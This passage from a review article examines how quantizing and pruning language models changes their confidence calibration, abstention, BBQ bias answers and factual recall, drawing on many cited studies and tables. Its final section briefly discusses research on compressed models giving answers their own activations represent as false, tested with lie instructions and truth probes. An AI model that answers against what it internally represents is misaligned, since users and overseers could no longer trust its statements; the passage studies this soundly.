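Average confidence barely changed, while the probability of the true answer fell in all four models. That probability is close to plain accuracy, because a model that puts 97% of its probability on one option gives the true answer nearly all of it when the model is right and very little when it is wrong. The compressed copies were mostly right less often, and their confidence didn't fall to match. The original LLaMA-7B had an accuracy of 56.9% and a calibration error of 37.8%, and compression raised that error by 4.1 points.

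On other benchmarks, calibration error rose in some cases and fell in others. Mistral's rose by 2.1 points on OpenBookQA and fell by 0.4 on PIQA. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two of the smallest models became less confident, and their calibration error fell by almost exactly as much as their confidence did. It fell by 2.9 points for BLOOM-560M and 3.5 for OPT-125M. Both had been overconfident, as in the first half of the worked example. LLaMA-7B's confidence fell from 75.8% to 69.0%, the largest change on BoolQ. As the margin model would suggest, confidence changed most on items where the original model had been unsure.

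The direction of the changes in calibration error is more informative than the absolute values in this study. On a story-completion benchmark, Mistral's average confidence was 16 points above its accuracy, so its ECE should have been at least 16%, but Proskurina and colleagues report 4.8%. They describe grouping items by the probability of the true answer instead of the chosen one, which may explain the difference.

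In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) give a cleaner view of what happens as precision falls. They quantized two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with the simplest rounding method and asked each model 1,200 multiple-choice questions with the options in eight different orders.

| Model | Bits | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 68% | 49% | 0.18 | 0.69 |
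| Qwen3-0.6B | 6 | 68% | 51% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | 68% | 35% | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 77% | 25% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 91% | 67% | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6 | 93% | 68% | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 90% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 | 62% | 27% | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In every row, ECE is almost exactly confidence minus accuracy. Calibration held at 8 and 6 bits. At 4 bits it got worse because accuracy fell while confidence did not change. The larger model lost much less. At 3 bits, accuracy was at chance level for both models, and the smaller one was more confident than it had been before quantization. GPTQ or AWQ would probably do less damage at the same number of bits, so these results show how calibration fails but don't predict how much it will worsen in a typical 4-bit build.

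Yang and colleagues tested quantized models closer to the ones people use. They made 4-bit versions of eight chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using the NF4 format from the bitsandbytes library and GPTQ with several kinds of fitting data. They ran each version on nine datasets, for 72 model-dataset pairs. Depending on the 4-bit version, accuracy was worse than the original model's in 76 to 85% of pairs, but ECE was worse in only 58 to 67%. The average change in ECE was small, between −0.01 and +0.02.

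The results for six of the datasets show why ECE got worse less often than accuracy did. The average confidence in the table is an estimate that weights the confidence on right and wrong answers by accuracy.

| Version | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.3% | 80.5% | 8.2 points | 84.2% | 70.7% |
| NF4 | 69.5% | 79.7% | 10.2 points | 83.5% | 71.0% |
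| GPTQ, fitted on random questions | 68.8% | 76.7% | 7.9 points | 80.6% | 68.2% |

The NF4 copies lost accuracy but kept most of their confidence, so they became more overconfident. The GPTQ copies lost slightly more accuracy, but their confidence fell by about as much, so ECE would not reveal the loss. The change in confidence also depended on the data used to fit GPTQ, averaging 5.8 points when Yang and colleagues used Wikipedia text and 3.7 points when they used random questions.

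A third study, *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), found that quantization did not change calibration in a consistent direction. Singh and Sajjad measured ACE in five models with up to 7 billion weights, at 8 and 4 bits. Calibration error stayed the same or rose in both Qwen models and tended to fall in Mistral-7B. Llama-2-7B was better calibrated at 8 bits but had mixed results at 4, while Phi-2 was stable at 4 bits and erratic at 8. Singh and Sajjad conclude that the effect on calibration is generally minor, but there were some large drops in confidence. At 4 bits, Llama-2-7B's confidence fell by 13% on a test of recognizing toxic comments and by 11% on PIQA, and Mistral-7B's fell by 10% on HellaSwag. A calibration score can miss changes like the one on the toxicity test, where Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell by 14%, about as much as its confidence.

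Part of the disagreement between studies may come from how they turn a model's output into a probability. Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, had 7-billion-weight Mistral models sort 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts into five types, such as "methods" or "conclusions". Each label takes three to five tokens. A tester can add up the log-probabilities of a label's tokens or average them, and both are common. For BioMistral, a version trained further on medical papers, the choice reversed the apparent effect of quantization:

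| Prompt | Scoring | ECE at 16 bits | ECE at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| With delimiters | Sum | 0.117 | 0.087 |
| With delimiters | Average | 0.259 | 0.299 |
| Without delimiters | Sum | 0.104 | 0.063 |
| Without delimiters | Average | 0.296 | 0.329 |

The worked example suggests a likely explanation. Averaging divides each score by three to five, which flattens the probabilities. BioMistral was overconfident with summed scores and probably underconfident with averaged ones. If the 4-bit copy was a little less confident than the original, its calibration would improve with summed scores and worsen with averaged ones. Rasmussen and Qin give no confidence intervals for ECE, so the individual differences may not be reliable. Still, the scoring rule changed BioMistral's ECE by at least 0.14 at every precision, while quantization changed it by at most about 0.04.

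### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination matters more than the level of confidence for finding mistakes, but fewer studies report it. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, AUROC was stable down to 6 bits. At 4 bits it fell from 0.78 to 0.75 in the larger model and from 0.69 to 0.56 in the smaller one, whose confidence then barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Quantization did less harm to the chat models that Yang and colleagues tested. In the originals, confidence was 13.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. This gap shrank to 12.5 points in both the NF4 and the GPTQ copies, although the two copies differed in how overconfident they were.

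Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, asked whether compression changes *where* a model's confidence is informative. The study gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and as a Q5_K_M build, a GGUF preset with between 5 and 6 bits per weight. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. Cacioli compared four subject areas on AUROC and on M-ratio, a measure from psychology:

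M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, which measures performance on the questions themselves. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the observed link between confidence and correctness if the model used its information ideally. An M-ratio of 1 means confidence is as informative as expected from the model's performance, and a lower value means it is less informative.

| Subject | AUROC, Q5_K_M | AUROC, 16-bit | M-ratio, Q5_K_M | M-ratio, 16-bit |
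|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.606 | 1.542 |
| History | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.615 | 0.470 |
| Geography | 0.629 | 0.668 | 1.210 | 0.798 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.643 | 1.352 | 1.436 |

Cacioli compared the two precisions after an attempt to improve a model's confidence in its weakest subject had failed. M-ratios from a Q5_K_M build had identified the weak subject, but the training and evaluation used 16-bit models. AUROC ranked the subjects in the same order at both precisions, while M-ratio moved arts from last place to first. Cacioli concludes that the ability to tell right from wrong answers survived quantization, and that the M-ratio ranking changed because M-ratio divides by d′, which changed by different amounts in different subjects.

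The stable AUROC ranking is encouraging but weak evidence. With only four subjects, two unrelated rankings would agree perfectly one time in 24, and at 16 bits the top three subjects are within 0.012 of each other. Mean AUROC across the subjects is perhaps more useful. It was 0.657 in the compressed build and 0.666 in the original, so discrimination was about the same overall.

The M-ratio result is weaker still. Three of the eight d′ values are below 0.5, and dividing by such small numbers makes the ratio unstable, as Cacioli acknowledges. The ranking also depends on tiny differences. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two precisions, but the values in the table give −0.2. Swapping arts and history, which are 0.009 apart in the compressed build, would make it +0.4. About half of the change in arts came from meta-d′ rather than d′. Meta-d′ was 0.54 in the compressed build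 and 0.86 at 16 bits, but confidence intervals for differences in meta-d′ elsewhere in the study were 0.6 to 0.9 wide, so a difference of 0.32 could easily be noise. The study, which covers one model and one build, is a good reason to avoid M-ratio when comparing builds, but it doesn't establish that quantization rearranges how well a model judges its own knowledge across subjects.

### Confidence stated in words

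Stated confidence is often uninformative even before compression. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion weights, when asked simply for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. If a model always states 95%, its confidence does almost nothing to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so compression can't make its discrimination much worse. Compression would still increase its calibration error, because its accuracy would fall while its stated confidence stayed at 95%.

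Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, used a more careful procedure in which a model produced several alternative answers to a question and then stated its confidence in the original one. As a second measure, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B on two question sets, running each model in full precision and in two 4-bit versions, one made with bitsandbytes and the other with GPTQ.

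The 4-bit copies scored worse in 41 of 48 comparisons. On stated confidence alone, they scored worse in 20 of 24, but most of the increases in error were under 7%. The three larger increases, of 24 to 48%, all came from the GPTQ copy of Llama. In one example, all three versions of a model correctly answered that large, sharp teeth matter least to a beaver building a home in water. The original and the bitsandbytes copy each gave a confidence of 0.75, while the GPTQ copy gave 0.25.

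These numbers probably overstate the damage to calibration, because both error measures also rise when accuracy falls. One was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.21. If a compressed copy is right 60% of the time and always states 60%, its ECE is still zero, but its Brier score is 0.24, 14% higher. The second measure, which Zhong and colleagues introduced as an upper bound on calibration error, would also rise by 14%. Some of the 41 worse scores could therefore come from lost knowledge alone.

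### Pruning and fine-tuned builds

Direct measurements of confidence in pruned language models are hard to find. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) is about fitting data, but its results suggest that calibration could vary widely among pruned models. After SparseGPT had removed 60% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 40.0% with web text as the fitting data and 58.8% with a balanced mixture. With Wanda, which leaves the surviving weights unchanged, accuracy stayed between 34.0% and 38.5% regardless of the fitting data. If confidence did not change with accuracy, two models pruned to the same degree by the same method could have very different calibration errors.

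Pruning might also reduce confidence much more than accuracy, as it did when Khan and Tiwari deleted layers from Laya, and could leave a model underconfident. One small model is not enough evidence to predict what pruning does to chat models, and deleting layers is much cruder than zeroing individual weights.

QLoRA fine-tunes a quantized model by freezing its 4-bit weights and training a small set of additional weights at higher precision. Sharma compared a QLoRA version of Gemma-2-2B with an instruction-tuned version quantized after training. The QLoRA model had an ECE of 0.038, compared with 0.293 for the model quantized after training, which was 23% more accurate. Sharma notes that the two models also differed in how much instruction tuning they had received, and Rasmussen and Qin cite research in which instruction tuning raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. The gap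 in ECE may therefore have existed before quantization, so it doesn't establish that QLoRA protects calibration. A fair test would give both models the same instruction data, train one at 16 bits before quantizing it and the other with QLoRA, and include the unquantized model as a reference.

### Repairing confidence after compression

The standard repair is *temperature scaling*. It divides the model's scores z for the possible answers by a constant T before converting them to probabilities:

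p = softmax(z / T)

A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. A tester chooses the T that best fits a set of questions with known answers. Suppose a model gives 95% to its answer on one two-option question and 70% on another. With T = 2, these become 81% and 60%, but their order and the model's choices stay the same. Temperature scaling can therefore correct the overall level of confidence, but it can't correct a wrong answer or make confidence a better guide to which answers are wrong. (With more than two options, scaling can change how a few questions rank by confidence, but never which options the model chooses.) In the 4-bit Qwen3-0.6B, where AUROC was 0.56, scaling could reduce the overconfidence, but confidence would still barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

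Temperature scaling works well when the main problem is the overall level of confidence. Rasmussen and Qin fitted a temperature for each precision on 200 sentences and tested it on another 200. For an instruction-tuned Mistral, ECE fell from 0.307 to 0.073 at 16 bits and from 0.309 to 0.081 at 4 bits. Yang and colleagues found that a fitted temperature brought the average ECE of 4-bit copies to at least 0.05 below that of the originals. This comparison favors the copies because the originals had no fitted temperature. Scaling also did not restore the copies' lost accuracy. Still, the comparison shows that quantization adds little calibration error relative to the error the originals already had.

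The right temperature can differ between builds. For the instruction-tuned Mistral it was 4.64 at 16 bits and 4.01 at 4 bits. For BioMistral it was 1.67 and 1.44, respectively. A tester should therefore fit the temperature on the build that people will run. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the same advice about confidence cutoffs.

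More flexible corrections adjust each option's score separately, so they can change which answer a model picks. In tests by Yang and colleagues, one such correction raised the compressed models' average accuracy on six datasets from 68.3% to 70.3%, but lowered their agreement with the original model's answers from 82% to 78%.

Zhong and colleagues instead trained a *soft prompt*, a series of 256 learned vectors placed before the user's text, and left the quantized weights unchanged. Error fell in 38 of 48 comparisons with the untreated copies. They trained and tested the prompt on questions from the same two benchmarks. It also raised a 4-bit Mistral's accuracy on one of them from 55.5% to 71.7%, so some of the improvement in their error measures must come from better answers.

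They also report that soft prompts beat temperature scaling, but the comparison is weak evidence about temperature scaling in general. Their temperature-scaled model had a Brier score of about 0.25, which is what a model would get by reporting 50% on every answer. Since Mistral was right about 65% of the time, always reporting 65% would have scored better, at about 0.23. Temperature scaling couldn't do this, because it can push the confidence in a yes-or-no judgment toward 50% but not toward 65%.

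To improve discrimination, a method needs information that the original confidence lacks. Khan and colleagues got it by asking each question four times with the options in different positions and averaging the probabilities. Their 4-bit Qwen3-0.6B chose whatever was in position A 78% of the time. Asked what to have at home during a power failure, it chose A in all four orders. Averaging canceled out this bias and gave "flashlights and extra batteries" 38% and the next option 24%. Across all questions, averaging raised the model's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.66 and lowered its ECE from 0.33 to 0.09. The share of the four runs that agreed with the final answer discriminated about as well as the averaged probability, with an AUROC of 0.65.

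Averaging takes four times as much computation, and it only helps if the model still has some knowledge to recover. At 3 bits, the same procedure reduced the smaller model's ECE from 0.51 to 0.05, lower than the 0.09 it reached at 4 bits, but the model's accuracy was only 26% on four-option questions, where random guessing would average 25%.

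## Abstention after compression

A system that runs a language model can decline a question in two ways. A rule outside the model can withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold, or the model can reply "I don't know", as it learned to do in training. Compression can change which answers the rule withholds by moving their confidence across a fixed threshold. It can also change when the model replies "I don't know" by altering the margin between that reply and the model's best guess. An operator can easily reset the threshold, but if the model loses its ability to abstain, restoring it may take more training.

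### Withholding answers below a threshold

Two numbers describe a system that sometimes declines. If it answers C questions correctly and E incorrectly out of N, then

coverage = (C + E) / N

risk = E / (C + E)

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in one score. A right answer gains 1 − τ points, a wrong answer loses τ, and declining scores zero, so at τ = 0.8 one wrong answer cancels out four right ones. An answer with probability p of being right scores p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ on average, so the system should answer whenever p is above τ.

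Suppose an operator sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.8 for a full-precision model and asks it 1,000 questions, in five groups of 200. The model's confidence in the groups is 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, and its accuracy matches. It answers the first two groups and gets 360 of those 400 questions right. The operator then keeps the same threshold for two compressed builds, each of which loses 5 points of accuracy in every group. Confidence rises to 0.97, 0.91, 0.82, 0.70 and 0.57 in one build and falls by 0.10 in every group in the other.

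| Version | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 360 | 40 | 40% | 10% | 40 |
| Build with higher confidence | 480 | 120 | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| Build with lower confidence | 180 | 20 | 20% | 10% | 20 |

The two builds retain the same amount of knowledge, but the first answers three times as many questions as the second and scores no better than a system that declines every question. The second would look unharmed to an operator who checks only the error rate. Moving the threshold to 0.85 for the first and 0.70 for the second makes both answer the original 400 questions, but with 60 errors instead of 40, because a new threshold doesn't restore lost knowledge. To get the risk back to 10%, the operator would have to reduce coverage to 20%.

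In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the NF4 copies lost accuracy but kept most of their confidence, so with a fixed confidence threshold they would mainly make more errors on the questions they answer. The GPTQ copies also lost confidence, so they would probably answer fewer questions as well.

A confidence rule can also fail when the questions change. Terven and colleagues fitted two rules for Qwen3-14B on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, one based on the model's own judgment of its answers and the other on a separately trained selector. On new TriviaQA questions, the selector did better, with 30.9% coverage and 14.5% risk, compared with 20.2% coverage and 23.0% risk for the model's own judgment. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector still beat the other rule but scored worse than declining every question. The experiment did not involve compression, but it suggests that operators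 should check a threshold on their own questions and their own build.

Thresholds still work on quantized models. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B that answered 67.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly. When it answered only the half with the lowest entropy (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the options), accuracy rose to 85.5%. In *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a 4-bit Qwen3-14B improved from 84.4% to 93.2% on grade-school math problems when it answered only the half it was more confident about. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the same model's entropy was almost useless for finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.52. Neither study ran the same filter on the 16-bit original, so the results don't show how much of the filter's benefit quantization removed.

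### Disagreement between two precisions

If compression mostly changes answers with small margins, disagreement between two copies of a model might signal a wrong answer. Khan and T tested this on 8,398 multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. An 8-bit copy answered each question, and a copy with fewer bits read the same prompt. The warning score was one minus the probability that the second copy assigned to the first copy's answer. They tried nine low-precision copies of the smaller model and three of the larger, chose the best for each model on half the questions, and tested it on the other half. A 6-bit copy was best for both models.

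| Warning score | Extra cost, in 8-bit passes | AUROC, 0.6B | AUROC, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit answer | 0 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with the 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Disagreement with a second 8-bit pass, options in a different order | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.809 |

Disagreement between precisions was therefore about as informative as entropy, which can be computed without a second copy. The margin model suggests this is because the second copy tends to disagree where the first copy's margin is small, which the first copy's own probabilities already show. In the smaller model, the rank correlation between the disagreement score and entropy was 0.83. Adding disagreement to the usual confidence measures raised AUROC by only 0.009 in the smaller model and 0.003 in the larger, where the confidence interval included zero.

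Changing the order of the options was more useful because it reveals a different weakness, the model's preference for certain positions. But it requires a second pass on every question, and an operator who also has a larger model may do better to skip that pass. Khan and T simulated sending the 0.6B model's most uncertain questions to the 1.7B model. For the same total computation, measured by the amount of weight data read, the entropy score, which needs no second pass, could send 51% of questions to the larger model, compared with 20% for the option-order score. Overall accuracy was 61.3% with the entropy score and 56.7% with the option-order score.

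Khan and T also tested whether the warning sign was specific to rounding. They added random noise to the smaller model's weights, with the same overall size as the 4-bit rounding error. The disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.550 for the 4-bit copy, an average of 0.597 for three noisy copies, and an average of 0.511 for two copies whose noise matched the rounding error group by group. Khan and T report no evidence of a signal specific to quantization.

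This comparison is limited because the 4-bit copy disagreed with the 8-bit answer on half of the questions, so its disagreement gave little information about any one of them. Scores for single noise draws also varied widely, from 0.468 to 0.649, and Khan and T did not test noise at the size of the 6-bit error, where disagreement worked best. The amount of damage seemed to matter more than its source. Across all the rounded and noisy copies, those that changed more answers gave worse warnings, and at 3 bits the score was slightly worse than chance.

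Another abstention rule applied outside the model is to sample several answers to the same question and decline to answer if they disagree. This would fail if compression made a model give the same answer more often across samples. Liu compared a 4-bit and an 8-bit build of Mistral-7B-Instruct on 30 TruthfulQA questions, with ten samples per question. Liu grouped answers by how many pairs of adjacent characters they shared and counted the questions on which all ten samples fell into one group.

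| Similarity needed to join a group | 4-bit build | 8-bit build |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63.3% (19 questions) | 26.7% (8 questions) |
| 0.7 | 6.7% (2 questions) | 6.7% (2 questions) |

At a similarity threshold of 0.6, the 4-bit build seems far more repetitive than the 8-bit build, but at 0.7 the two look identical. Their average similarities, 0.608 for the 4-bit build and 0.576 for the 8-bit build, fall on either side of 0.6, so a slight difference in wording could move many questions across that threshold. Liu treats 0.7 as the meaningful threshold and concludes that quantization does not distort the measurement. But two questions per build are too few to support that conclusion, and character overlap is a crude measure of shared meaning. The check does not settle whether 4-bit models give more consistent answers.

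### When the right answer is "cannot be determined"

Most of the evidence on the trained habit of abstaining comes from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). In a typical item, a man and a woman are at an engineering event, and the model must say which of them is the engineer by choosing the man, the woman or "unknown". "Unknown" is correct in the *ambiguous* version, where the text doesn't identify the engineer, and wrong in the *disambiguated* version, where it does.

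Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave 12,148 ambiguous items to three chat models at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits, with five samples per item. They quantized the models by rounding weights in groups of 64. Among the items on which the original model never chose the stereotyped person, they counted those on which each quantized version did so at least once.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
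|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

Most of the change came between 4 and 3 bits. Perplexity did not predict which model would change most. Mistral's perplexity rose least at 3 bits, but it developed new stereotyped answers at nearly three times Qwen's rate. The reported averages also imply that the 3-bit build chose the stereotyped person in about nine out of ten samples on changed items, so the changes were not stray samples.

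This count can only go up, because it starts from items with no stereotyped answers. On items where the original models already favored the stereotype, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits. The totals across all items therefore show the net shift better. The last row of this table is the remainder after subtracting the two rates that Rath and Maliakkal report.

| Answer, average of three models | 16 bits | 3 bits | Change (points) |
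|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 76.4% | 63.1% | −13.3 |
| Stereotyped person | 17.5% | 24.2% | +6.7 |
| Other person | 6.1% | 12.7% | +6.6 |

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantization weakens a model's ability to recognize ambiguity, and that the model then falls back on stereotypes from its original training. The totals support the first claim better than the second. As abstentions fell, answers naming each of the two people rose by about the same amount, and the stereotyped share of answers that named a person fell from 74% to 66%.

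General damage could also explain much of the change. Suppose a 3-bit build chose one of the three options at random on 31% of items and otherwise behaved like the original. It would answer "unknown" 63% of the time and choose the stereotyped person 22% of the time, close to the observed 24%. Separating a specific loss of abstention from a general loss of competence would also require disambiguated items, which this study left out.

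Pruning can do much more damage. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) used the same items to test Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini after random, magnitude and Wanda pruning removed 10 to 70% of their weights. These are the results for Wanda at 70%, again with the last column calculated as the remainder.

| Model | "Unknown", original → pruned | Stereotyped person | Other person |
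|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.9% → 33.7% | 6.5% → 33.2% | 0.6% → 33.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.5% → 26.5% | 28.2% → 40.5% | 11.3% → 33.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 79.8% → 27.0% | 14.9% → 38.1% | 5.3% → 34.9% |

The pruned Gemma chose each option a third of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. Its perplexity had risen more than sevenfold, so its answers reflect general damage to the model rather than prejudice. The other two models still leaned slightly toward the stereotype.

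The results at 50% are more relevant to models that people might run. The share of stereotyped answers barely changed in Gemma and Phi, although their perplexity rose by 47% and 28%. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but its share of stereotyped answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%. Rath and Maliakkal call this a paradox of smart pruning, because a method that protects fluency can hide a change in behavior, but it occurred in only one of the three models.

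Random choice can't explain Mistral's result, because it would produce the stereotyped answer only a third of the time. Stronger stereotyping could explain it, but so could less frequent abstention alone. When the original Mistral named a person, it chose the stereotyped one 71% of the time. If the pruned model kept that preference and abstained on 33 fewer items in every 100, its stereotyped answers would rise by about 24 points, which matches the observed increase. Its "unknown" rate would then be about 27%, and if the true rate was higher, the preference must have grown.

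Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, tested the underlying preference more directly. They took questions that a model had answered with "unknown", removed that option and made the model choose between the two people in the question. Choices across social categories followed almost the same pattern at full precision and at 4 bits, with correlations of at least 0.975 and a typical difference of about one percentage point. Quantization to 4 bits therefore seems to change how often a model abstains more than whom it would name. Paxton and colleagues did not run this test at 3 bits or on pruned models, where the preference might change too.

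Quantization can make models abstain more. One study compared 50 quantized builds of ten models, with 135 million to 12 billion weights, on ambiguous items and on disambiguated items, where the text contains the answer. Biased answers became less common in 26 builds, but 20 of those also answered "unknown" more often on the disambiguated items. A test with only ambiguous items would have made those 20 builds look improved.

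The largest change was in an 8-bit build of SmolLM2-1.7B that rounded activations as well as weights. As shares of all items, biased answers fell by 15.1 points, correct uses of "unknown" rose by 11.3, and incorrect uses rose by 16.0. Overall accuracy fell only from 43.3% to 42.9%, so correct answers that named a person must have fallen by nearly 12 points. The 4-bit build of Qwen3-1.7B changed in the opposite direction, with more biased answers and fewer incorrect uses of "unknown".

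Paxton and colleagues asked every question with five differently worded prompts. Incorrect uses of "unknown" moved in the same direction under all five prompts in only 13 of the 50 builds. If each direction were a coin toss, about three builds would show this consistency by chance, so some builds probably have a consistent tendency. For most of them, though, whether quantization seems to make the model abstain more or less can depend on the prompt's wording. This fits with each build having its own offset, as Kaya found for refusals, and weakens any general claim that compression makes models stop saying "unknown". Heavy damage is the main exception, because a model that chooses at random will abstain less than one that had learned to abstain on most ambiguous questions.

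### Unanswerable questions and penalties for guessing

BBQ offers "unknown" as an option, which makes abstaining easier than it is in conversation. Other tests use open questions with missing information or false assumptions, but they mostly cover uncompressed models. One exception is the comparison of compression methods by von Rad and colleagues, which includes unanswerable questions and bears on whether honesty fails before capability. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that even leading models often give definite answers to such questions, and that larger models do hardly better on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), however, found that larger reasoning models tend to abstain more.

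The effect of compression on abstention is harder to measure when the full-precision model already abstains poorly. In *AbstentionBench*, models recognized almost all the questions they should have abstained on in one dataset and almost none in another. If the original model abstains on 2% of unanswerable questions, its compressed copy's rate can fall by at most two percentage points, and a tester might wrongly conclude that abstention had survived.

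A better test would also penalize wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that does this. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm that runs it, the benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. The firm also reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

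hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + declined)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. The one with a rate of 60% gives 36 wrong answers and scores 4 (40 minus 36), while the one with a rate of 5% gives 3 wrong answers and scores 37.

Developers have published Omniscience scores for at least two compressed builds, but not how often those builds guessed. NVIDIA (2026) reports a score of 27.6 for a 4-bit build of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compared with 28.1 for an 8-bit version. On a separate page, NVIDIA (2026) reports 16.63 for a 4-bit build of its Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and 17.50 for the 16-bit version. NVIDIA doesn't explain on either page whether the score is accuracy or the index that penalizes wrong answers.

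If the scores are accuracy, they don't measure guessing. Even if they are the index, a stable score could hide a large change. A model that answers 30% of questions correctly and 12.5% incorrectly scores 17.5, as does one that answers 45% correctly and 27.5% incorrectly, but their hallucination rates are 18% and 50%. Comparisons over time are also complicated because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. A useful test of a compressed build would run both precisions on the same version of the benchmark and publish the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers.

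## Truthfulness: what compressed models say and what they represent

A compressed model can give a false answer because it has lost a fact or because it repeats a popular falsehood, such as the belief that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach. It may also give an answer that its own activations represent as false, and only this kind of failure is dishonest.

The wrong answer can look the same in each case. To find the cause, a tester can ask the question again in neutral terms, or train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) tested models with 7 to 72 billion weights using neutral questions, instructions to lie, probes and a benchmark of popular misconceptions. They compared 16-bit originals with 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds and 2-bit AQLM builds.

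AQLM encodes weights in groups of eight, using patterns from learned lists, rather than rounding each weight separately. The "1x16" variant uses one pattern from a list of 65,536, while the "2x8" variant adds two patterns, one from each of two lists of 256. Both take 16 bits per group, or 2 bits per weight.

### Lost facts

Models quantized to 8 or 4 bits usually recall slightly fewer facts. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) reports that factual recall generally gets worse, especially in the smaller models of a family, but never badly enough to rule quantization out. Recall even improved in some cases, which is expected if quantization error can favor either the right or the wrong answer when the two are nearly tied.

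Fu and colleagues tested knowledge with simple statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India," and asked each model to answer "True" or "False". They also negated the statements and joined them in pairs with "both … and" or "either … or". Half of the joined statements are true, so guessing would score about 50% on them.

| Model | Version | Plain | Negated | Both … and | Either … or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
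| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit | 97.2% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 55.9% |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 95.1% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 54.6% |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 96.8% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 59.4% |
| | AQLM 1x16, 2-bit | 85.1% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 48.8% |
| | AQLM 2x8, 2-bit | 68.5% | 49.4% | 81.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16-bit | 96.3% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 58.2% |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 94.1% | 90.4% | 73.7% | 41.6% |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 95.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 55.4% |
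| Llama-3-70B | 16-bit | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 97.5% | 96.2% | 96.7% | 90.7% |
| | AQLM 1x16, 2-bit | 96.3% | 94.4% | 93.7% | 68.8% |

All eleven 4-bit builds in the study lost accuracy on plain statements, but by at most 2.2 points. On negated statements, some builds gained accuracy and others lost it, by up to 3 points.

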